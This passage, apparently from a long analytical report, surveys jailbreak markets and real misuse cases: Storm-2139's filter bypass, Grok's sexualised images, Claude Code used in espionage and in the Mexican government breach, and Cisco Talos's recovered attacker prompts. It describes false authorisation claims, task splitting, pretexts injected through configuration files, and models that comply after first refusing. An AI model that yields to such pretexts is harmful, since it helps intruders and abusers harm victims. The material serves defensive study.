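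OpenAI replaced its earlier jailbreak benchmark of fixed prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapts and escalates, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This is probably a better test of current threats, but the scores don't measure how many old prompts still work.

### Why people share jailbreaks

Curiosity and amusement are the best-documented motives. Albert told Fortune that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game, and a 16-year-old who wrote his own prompts told Inverse that it was "just fun". *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025) describes an interview study that also found people attacking models out of curiosity and creativity. People who agree to interviews probably have more innocent motives than the average jailbreaker.

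Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed chatbot users in general, not specifically people who share jailbreak prompts. Of the 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024, about a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused. Their reasons included curiosity, fun and looking for information. The share who paste in jailbreak prompts may be smaller, because the question was broad enough to include people who merely rephrased a request.

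Another motive is writing sexual fiction. 404 Media describes a community that makes thousands of role-play characters, many of them pornographic, and shares them for free. Jailbreaking is part of the hobby because commercial models often refuse to write sexual scenes. There is less direct evidence about violent fiction. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, so it can be hard to tell from the text whether someone wants a story or is using one as cover.

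Sharing jailbreaks can also earn people status, though it is harder to document how much this motivates them. Jailbreak Chat ranked prompts by votes, Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers within months, and a few people, such as the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, have become well known for breaking new models. Others share prompts because they want money or help with crime, and they tend to meet elsewhere.

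### The trade on criminal forums

Bitsight, a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats, studied the trade in jailbreaks from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports jailbreak activity on forums and in code repositories, Telegram channels and private messages. One post on the site DarkForums has advertised a free ChatGPT jailbreak since 2023. If the prompt has not changed since then, it probably no longer works.

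Buyers can't easily judge what they are getting. Stevens writes that the early prompts were unverified and often failed. The security company ZeroFox reported that in June 2026 a user of the forum Exploit asked whether anyone had tested a supposed jailbreak on Anthropic's newest models, and said that Telegram channels and bots were selling prompts cheaply. The evidence from these forums shows what people want and what sellers promise, but not how often the prompts work or how many crimes they have made possible.

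Bitsight found users replacing the single copied prompt with repeatable routines, in which they disguise a request, try it on several models and repeat it after a refusal. This change makes sense in light of the tests, because a routine lets users vary the wording instead of reusing the same text. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* reports that criminals now look for private prompts, models without restrictions, access to paid models, coding agents and stolen AI assets.

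Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes the same decline from the users' side. People asking for Claude jailbreaks on criminal forums were told that the easy public prompts were gone, and that developing new ones was expensive because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts. Some turned to task splitting, while others circulated a package for a coding agent that hides the jailbreak in a project's configuration file, so the user doesn't have to paste it into a chat. Its promoters posted screenshots of malware it had supposedly produced, but these are weak evidence that it works.

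Attackers can also run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Security companies disagree about how far criminals have adopted such models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a growing preference for them, because they are predictable and no provider can close the account. Check Point also found plenty of interest, but concluded that commercial models were still more productive. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Both companies rely on forum posts, and the most capable criminals may not discuss their methods there.

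The prices suggest that access without refusals is worth more than a jailbreak prompt. ReliaQuest saw subscriptions to a copy of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, on sale for $15 or $50 a month. One seller offered accounts in the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for vetted security teams, at prices that started at $140 and rose to $600 as demand grew. ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the seller had the accounts, but one forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one.

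## Storm-2139: bypassing image filters for sexual deepfakes

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that supplied both jailbreaks and access to models, which sellers on criminal forums often advertise separately. Microsoft took the network to court in December 2024. Some of the network's customers used DALL·E, an OpenAI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to create sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Approved businesses could use DALL·E through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

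Almost everything known about the network comes from Microsoft, its opponent in court. The company left the prompts and images out of its filings to avoid spreading them. The public record therefore contains much more detail about how the operation worked than about what its users typed, and it includes no success rate.

### Who did what, and why

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139's members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted and supplied it, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images.

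The roles of creator and provider seem to have overlapped. Microsoft's announcement names four people as the main developers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. But its diagram lists only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, groups all four as suppliers of infrastructure. It also alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the website and code for the program that customers used. These are Microsoft's allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

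The providers wanted money, and stolen API keys kept their costs low. Microsoft hasn't said how much they earned. After the case became public, someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers to say that one of the group's servers had more than 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of service. The email is weak evidence because Microsoft suspected that several of the people who emailed were members trying to blame each other.

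Many users, but not all, wanted sexual images of celebrities. The complaint describes seven users without giving their real names, and alleges that four of them made "misogynist, non-consensual intimate images of celebrities". The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access to the same service but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. They may have wanted to use an expensive model without paying full price. A count of the network's customers would therefore overstate how many made abusive images.

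The filings don't explain why people used DALL·E instead of an unfiltered open-weight image model. Convenience is a likely reason, because the network's program let people use stolen keys without writing any code.

### How the stolen keys and the filter bypass fitted together

Someone with a stolen key still had to get past Azure's filters, which also apply to paying customers. Classifiers checked both the prompt and the resulting image for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Another safeguard rewrote image prompts, partly to control how the model depicted public figures. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit pictures from the model's training data.

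The stolen key got attackers past Microsoft's checks on who could use the service and its monitoring of accounts for repeated abuse. Microsoft normally emails the customer when it confirms abuse, so its warnings would have gone to the victim of the theft.

Microsoft's two accounts differ on how the group got the keys. The announcement says members collected them from public sources, where developers sometimes accidentally leave keys in code they publish. The complaint says the precise method is unknown for all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website known for trading data from security breaches. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

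The network used two programs to get past the filters. One gave users a simple screen for requesting images, and the other, a relay server, passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The first program also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts, and reported when a filter had refused one. According to Microsoft, these features helped the group work out how to get around the filters. Azure also tells ordinary customers about refusals, so part of the advantage was probably that users could keep trying without risking their own accounts. The sellers also gave customers detailed instructions for making forbidden content.

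This method is more like the programs that rewrite a jailbreak after each refusal than like a fixed prompt such as DAN. To get past Azure's safeguards, someone had to find keys, write software and study the filters, but once they had done so, their customers needed much less skill.

Storm-2139, part of a wider trade in stolen model access, apparently also targeted companies other than Microsoft. The complaint alleges that Yuen adapted the relay for Google's cloud service, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that Krysiak and Tấn had versions that worked with several other companies' models.

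Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. According to Microsoft's complaint, the misuse produced "thousands of harmful images" and continued until at least September, and it would have gone on longer if the company hadn't cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. Microsoft seeks damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing technical protections. That would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of the two claims that calculate damages this way, but these amounts don't measure the harm to the people in the images.

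### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft filed the case against ten unidentified defendants on 19 December 2024 in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the company described as instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). When the filings became public in January 2025, members of the group began speculating online about who the defendants were. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to accuse other members.

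In February Microsoft named the four alleged developers. It withheld the names of people it had identified in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois for a similar reason. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and abroad.

Little seems to have become public since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations that runs to June 2026, says that the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no arrest or judgment in this case, although it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in other cases. The seizure and the new keys probably stopped this service for a time. It is unknown whether the group's members started again elsewhere, but the complaint warned that they probably would if they obtained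 more keys.

The case also reveals little about the harm to the people in the images. Microsoft's seven legal claims cover computer intrusion, copyright protection, trademarks, racketeering, trespass and interference with contracts. All concern injuries to Microsoft, its customers or other companies. The celebrities aren't parties to the case, and Microsoft withheld their names to protect their privacy. Its filings don't establish where the images ended up or how many people saw them.

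### Grok and the images that needed no bypass

A year later, users of the social network X could get sexualised images of real people just by asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's account on X could alter photographs on request and post the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to sexualise photographs of women and children. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had altered.

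Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported two estimates of the scale, one by their own newspaper, The New York Times, and the other by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

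| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | 9 days | 11 days |
| All images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | A random sample of 20,000 |
| People included | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

Both estimates used software to classify the images, and the newspaper's staff checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's exact count as 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images. With a sample that large, chance would shift the result by less than one percentage point. The Center's definition affects the result more, because it includes anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear. Neither estimate tested for consent,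 so 3 million is not a count of non-consensual images.

The Center also estimated that more than 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This estimate is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the true number would probably be between about 19,000 and 28,000, but this range doesn't account for mistakes in judging people's ages.

By the newspaper's lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, while Microsoft attributed thousands of harmful images to Storm-2139 over roughly two months. The two figures measure different things, and Microsoft may have traced only some of the network's output. The gap also reflects Grok's wider reach, not only its weak safeguards. Grok was built into a large social network whose owner had publicised the feature, whereas Storm-2139 was a clandestine service. The Center's chief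 executive, Imran Ahmed, said that earlier "nudifying" tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use.

The victims differed too. Microsoft's account of Storm-2139 concentrates on celebrities. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women whose pictures Grok had altered, but also people who appeared to be ordinary users of X. The images were public, so the people in them could see them, and one woman replied to demand that Grok delete hers. Some users may have wanted to publicly humiliate someone, but their motives can't be determined from the counts.

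Most of these requests were probably not jailbreaks, because users had little to get around. A survey of jailbreaks would therefore miss much of this episode, even though the episode produced far more sexualised images than Storm-2139 is known to have made.

### What xAI changed, and the legal response

On 8 January 2026 X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X went further on 14 January and said that nobody would be able to ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most such requests but still accepted some for slightly less revealing clothes. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, so users could try there if the account refused their requests.

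Grok's remaining safeguards seem to have been weak. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't say when Reuters found this.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom called the company's changes a "welcome development" but continued the inquiry. On 14 October it announced that it had begun deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and of complaints. X can respond to any provisional findings before Ofcom makes a final decision. Authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States have also opened investigations.

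In the United States, people who say that Grok harmed them have sued xAI directly. A federal judge in California allowed a group of women to sue anonymously over sexual deepfakes, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In a separate class action, survivors of child sexual abuse allege that xAI trained Grok on images of their abuse (Johnson, 2026, *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*).

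Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, in November 2026. The states argue that Grok's maker removed standard safeguards to attract users, whereas Microsoft had argued in court that criminals defeated its safeguards. They allege that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" and that the company marketed a mode designed to produce nudity (Johnson, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon hit SpaceX with fresh lawsuits over Grok-created CSAM*). Musk has sometimes said that Grok only puts people in swimwear, and at other times that the US constitution protects deepfake pornography as free speech. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to misrepresent their products. They want the court to order restitution for victims, impose civil penalties and stop SpaceX from advertising or profiting from the feature.

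## Two intrusions run through Claude: a 2025 espionage campaign and the Mexican government breach

Storm-2139's customers used a jailbroken model to make pictures, but in two later cases attackers used one to break into computer networks. Both cases involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on a computer as well as write code. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group it links to the Chinese state using the agent for espionage, and that winter an unidentified intruder used it against Mexican government bodies. In both cases, the attackers told the model they were doing legitimate security work.

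The evidence for the two cases is very different. Anthropic reconstructed the espionage campaign from its own records and has not published the prompts. The intruder in the Mexican government breach left conversations with Claude exposed online, where a security company found them.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. It had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* confuses the two numbers in its opening, which reports that the group breached at least 30 organisations. If a handful means three to six, the group got into 10% to 20% of its targets.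 Anthropic hasn't said how often Claude refused, so the jailbreak's own success rate can't be calculated.

To persuade Claude to take part, the attackers first claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to the jailbreak. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic says the attackers told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. The first version is a false authorisation claim, and the second is closer to a persona prompt. The attackers may have used both.

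They also used task splitting. The group built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, to divide each intrusion into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude. One copy might look for weak points in a network while another checked whether a password worked. Security staff do both jobs routinely, so each looked legitimate on its own. The framework kept track of the whole intrusion and combined the results.

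Task splitting probably hid less of the attack's purpose in the later stages. Claude sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, which is hard to explain as part of a defensive test, and it kept track of individual intrusions over several days. Anthropic doesn't explain how the attackers got Claude to do this. Later requests may have looked like more of the same job once Claude had accepted the cover story.

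Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Account monitoring therefore exposed misuse that safety training had failed to prevent, but only after the group had stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and closing Claude accounts would not have removed those teams.

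### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In its summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The company doesn't define its unit of work. It based the estimate on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak of the activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary first said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) The full report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to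 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the total working time. That share leaves out the time people spent building the framework, and it may understate their role because a two-minute decision can matter more than hours of searching.

Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

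In June 2026 Anthropic compared the campaign with other misuse in a study of 832 banned accounts. The study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but the group had used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The median attacker in the study used 16, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many as GTG-1002, and several low-risk ones used more.

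Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to how the group connected these techniques. Claude carried out successive stages of an intrusion and chose what to examine next, although a person directed the final download of stolen data. The explanation is reasonable, but the score is not independent evidence for it. Anthropic designed the score to give points for hostile intent, for tools that can act automatically, and for actual or potential damage. A state-backed campaign run through a coding agent would score highly on all three.

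### The dispute over the 2025 campaign

Many security researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none and did not name the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing systems could detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that little of the information could be verified. It also notes that a month earlier the security company Volexity had published indicators of compromise in its report on a suspected Chinese group using AI.

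Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and later co-wrote the June 2026 study, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the traces privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Sharing them privately helps those partners defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public verify the story. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, has since added an entry on the campaign, but it follows Anthropic's description closely and so adds little confirmation.

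Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published open-weight models that competed with Anthropic's, so it had an interest in the argument too. Neither company's interests are evidence for or against Anthropic's account of the campaign.

Others wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose provider could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. This is speculation, and the group may just have found Claude better than the models it could run privately. Klein said that the attribution to China relied on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on the choice of targets. Smaller clues were that the hackers kept office hours, took weekends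 off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

The argument over the campaign's autonomy is partly about what "autonomy" means. In its summary, Anthropic called the campaign a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein described it as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part. CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work.

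Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how much of this was new. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought the operation was closer to advanced automation than true autonomy. She said existing software could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought Anthropic had probably overstated parts of the story, but found some details convincing, including the task splitting and the small share of targets breached. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial and said the novelty was that the AI largely coordinated them.

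These views are compatible, because Claude could have carried out 80% to 90% of the steps while people did the hardest part and made the most important decisions. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This fits the upper end of Anthropic's range, since a person who does only 10% of the work can get through ten times as much. If Claude did 80%, a person could get through five times as much.

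But both estimates come from Anthropic, and neither compares Claude with ordinary automation. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, defended the report against the complaint about familiar techniques, arguing that one would expect such a group to use freely available hacking software. That is a fair reason to find the report plausible, but it doesn't show which tasks AI accelerated.

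### How the Mexican intruder got past Claude's refusals

More is known about the jailbreak in the Mexican case. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the intruder's conversations with Claude while looking for public traces of recent attacks. It published its first findings in late February 2026, on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and a technical report in April. The attacks ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

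The intruder's first target was Mexico's federal tax authority. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the intruder claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding and reporting security flaws. But the intruder also told Claude to delete logs and hide its command history. Claude called these instructions red flags and replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". Thomson Reuters reports that Claude also asked for verification.

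The intruder then stopped arguing. According to Thomson Reuters, three minutes after the suspicious instructions, the intruder gave Claude a guide to penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Claude saved the guide as part of the standing instructions for later sessions and became much more cooperative.

Jailbreaking Claude probably took less than the 40 minutes given in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...*. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) reports that about 40 minutes passed between Claude's initial refusal and the first commands on a live government server. That period also included breaking into the server.

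It is hard to tell why the guide worked, because the intruder changed several things at once. The guide may have made the work look professional. Claude may also have given standing instructions more weight than a message typed into the conversation. That would fit with Check Point's discovery in early 2026 that users of criminal forums were sharing a jailbreak hidden in a coding agent's configuration file. Or it may have helped that the intruder stopped debating the point that had made Claude suspicious.

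Claude did not comply with every request. Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, wrote that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to make certain tools. Anthropic also said Claude occasionally refused after the attacks had begun, and that the intruder kept probing until something worked. Published summaries of Gambit's findings don't include the number of refusals, so we can't calculate a success rate here either.

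SOCRadar reports 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Claude generated about 75% of the commands that the intruder ran remotely on the victims' systems.

The intruder also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, then fed the resulting 2,597 reports back to Claude. Because the intruder split the work between two companies' models, neither company could see the whole operation in its own records. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts and that its tools had refused attempts to break its rules. If Gambit's count is right, GPT-4.1 must still have answered many of the intruder's requests, perhaps because summarising server data looks like ordinary maintenance.

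### What the intruder took, and what the agencies said

Gambit's technical report covers nine public bodies. SOCRadar summarises the losses as follows.

| Public body | Records the intruder reportedly took |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records |
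| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 bid records |
| Tamaulipas state government; Mexico City health department | Systems breached, but no records listed |

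These are counts of records, not people. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer records probably include companies, people who have died, or duplicates. Other details are unsettled. In February Gambit had counted ten agencies and a financial institution, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. SOCRadar describes a single operator, and Live Science a small group. Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was involved.

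The intruder seems to have wanted government identities and asked Claude where else to find them, so some of the targets may have been opportunistic. The intruder also built a system for forging tax certificates from live government data. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) reports that the forgeries had an invalid digital signature but looked genuine in manual checks. The forgeries suggest fraud, but in February Gambit said it was unclear what, if anything, the intruder had done with the stolen identities.

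Several of the agencies disputed the findings. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's government said the attack had affected only federal networks. The tax authority also dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Mexico's digital agency declined to comment. In December officials had said they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant these breaches.

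Gambit's account has some outside support. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help analyse the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files and other traces of the attack. This is good evidence that the intruder targeted the utility, but it doesn't confirm the size of the thefts elsewhere.

The utility also resisted better than the other victims. SOCRadar credits the utility's up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords, which kept the intruder from moving much further through the network. Dragos concluded that current AI models don't give attackers new abilities against industrial equipment, but can help someone already inside an organisation's ordinary network notice it.

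Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models at the time, included probes that could disrupt such misuse. The company didn't say whether it had noticed the intruder before Gambit did. Research by Unit 42 appears to link the operation to a group of attackers who were still setting up infrastructure in June 2026, so the bans may not have ended it.

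### The same pretext in different hands

Both a well-funded espionage group and an apparently lone intruder got Claude's help by claiming to do security work. In the Mexican case, Claude flagged instructions that contradicted this claim, since honest testers document their work. Safeguards that check for such contradictions can catch careless attackers, but more careful attackers will keep their instructions consistent with their story.

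The two attackers supervised Claude very differently. GTG-1002 put its effort into building the framework and then needed to make only a few important decisions per campaign. The intruder in the Mexican breach typed an average of about 120 prompts for each of the nine public bodies. A prompt can be trivial, so these counts aren't directly comparable, but the intruder was clearly much more involved in the details. Yet Claude's estimated share of the work was similar, at 80% to 90% for GTG-1002 and 75% of remote commands in Mexico. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence of how closely a person directed the model.

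The two attackers also benefited from Claude in different ways. Klein thought GTG-1002 mainly gained scale, because each operator could do far more. The intruder in the Mexican breach also worked faster, and learned about unfamiliar systems by asking Claude to explain them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further operations using Claude by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and people with political motives.

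We can't say which intrusion did more harm. The Mexican breach has larger documented losses, including medical records and details of domestic violence victims, though some agencies deny these losses. Anthropic has published much less about what GTG-1002 stole, and a small number of secrets from a government or technology company could matter more than millions of routine records.

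## What attackers typed: prompt logs recovered by Cisco Talos

Gambit's discovery in the Mexican case involved one intruder. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, described a larger collection of prompts from attackers who used coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini. These tools save a record of each session, including what the user typed, on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos found the records because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

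Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs, and reports that most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. By contrast, Base64 encoding was the third most common method in Pillar's 2024 telemetry from business chatbots. The difference may come from the targets. Many people who ask a coding agent to attack a system do so for a living, so a claim of permission could easily be true, whereas a customer has no professional reason to read a support bot's hidden instructions.

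Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection", but models refused repeatedly in several of its cases. Talos doesn't say how many attackers or prompts it studied, and it seldom names the model, so readers can't tell from its findings which provider's safeguards work best. The kind of evidence also varies from case to case.

| Case | What Talos recovered | The attacker's justification |
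|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service operator | Conversations, but not all the files they mention | Testing protection for a home network |
| Bulk-mail operator | Five sessions | The recipients had used the operator's own website |
| Theft of passwords and source code | Instructions, settings and output, but no conversations | Unknown |
| Cryptocurrency mining on other people's computers | Conversations, but none about the mining tools | None recorded for the mining |
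| Russian-speaking fraud operator | Saved memories and instructions | Authorised security testing |
| Spanish-speaking operator targeting Telegram apps | Conversations, settings and the agent's reports | Persona of a criminal hacker |
| Hephaestus, an automated attack framework | Agents' instructions and traces of attacks | Small tasks in neutral wording |
| Bug hunter in a real programme | Instructions and findings | Written permission, apparently genuine |
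| Inexperienced bug hunter | Conversations | Bug bounty |
| Brazilian security tester | 64 sessions | Security testing and ownership of the targets |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Two very long sessions | Hacking contest |

The records of the password-theft case contain no conversations, so they show what the operator wanted but not whether the model ever refused. The operator had approved 121 kinds of command in advance, so the agent could run them without asking. This removed a safeguard, but that safeguard mainly protects users from the agent's mistakes, and here the user was the attacker. The target list held 9,180 internet hosts, and the stolen files appear to come from 54 of them. That would put the success rate of the break-ins at about 0.6%, which doesn't measure how often the model complied.

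The cryptomining case is even weaker evidence of a jailbreak. The operator had as many as 582 machines mining at once and received payments in a wallet. In the recovered conversations, though, the model repairs services and manages servers, and nothing connects it to the mining tools. The operator also discussed having several AI agents run the work together, but Talos found no evidence that this system was ever active.

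### Claims of ownership

Talos lists ownership claims among the most common methods. In one case, someone asked for tools for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The person claimed to be testing protection developed for home networks. After some discussion of the target, the model wrote the tools. The person seemed to understand little of the code and referred to the supposed tests as attacks. Later messages showed that the traffic came from nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

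Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* implies that the operator used the model's tools to gain control of the televisions. Talos wrote only that the operator seemed to control them already. If the operator did already control them, the model helped someone use a network of hijacked devices but may not have helped create it.

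The Brazilian case is harder to judge because some of the work looks legitimate. The operator tested a staging site (a copy of a website used for trials), kept test spreadsheets and supplied a report that named a security company. In some conversations, the operator briefly said that they owned a site or server just before active attacks on it. The operator also acknowledged that one address belonged to a shared host rather than the application under test, but later had the model try passwords against it. A person with real permission to test one system can therefore use the same words to get help attacking another.

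That operator gained little from the model's cooperation in at least one attack. The model tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website and never logged in.

### Bug bounties and contests

Attackers also described their work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems that the organisers built for the purpose. Both labels imply that the owner has agreed to the attack, and the contest label also implies that there is no real victim.

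The Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly told the model that the work was a contest, although the targets appeared to be live AI and video services. They wanted to use AI models without paying for enough quota, and to watch video without an account or subscription. Some of the video came from surveillance cameras, so the victims included the people being watched as well as the companies.

Over two sessions the model carried out more than 4,200 actions, mostly commands. It found several recordings, some nearly a day long, that anyone could open without logging in. The operator later asked it to take over a server, and it tried repeatedly but failed. TechRadar reports that hackers used a similar pretext in an attack on Taiwan, telling the models that it was a routine test of cyber readiness.

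### How one claim reversed a correct objection

The bulk-mail case is the clearest example of a model identifying a problem and then finding reasons to dismiss it. The operator had tens of millions of records from different sources and wanted to find out which email addresses still worked by sending real messages and seeing which ones arrived. Each message announced a privacy update from Tubely, a social website that the operator appears to have run between 2009 and 2011.

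When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model distinguished between a company checking its own list of subscribers and a company writing to strangers. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and pointed out that BigBasket customers, whose data made up one of the lists, had never signed up for Tubely. A message about their "account" would therefore suggest a relationship that might not exist.

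The operator disputed the legal point, and the model partly conceded it. But the model maintained that US law forbids deceptive headers in commercial email, and that writing to people about accounts they didn't have was a problem. Argument alone had not yet changed its main conclusion.

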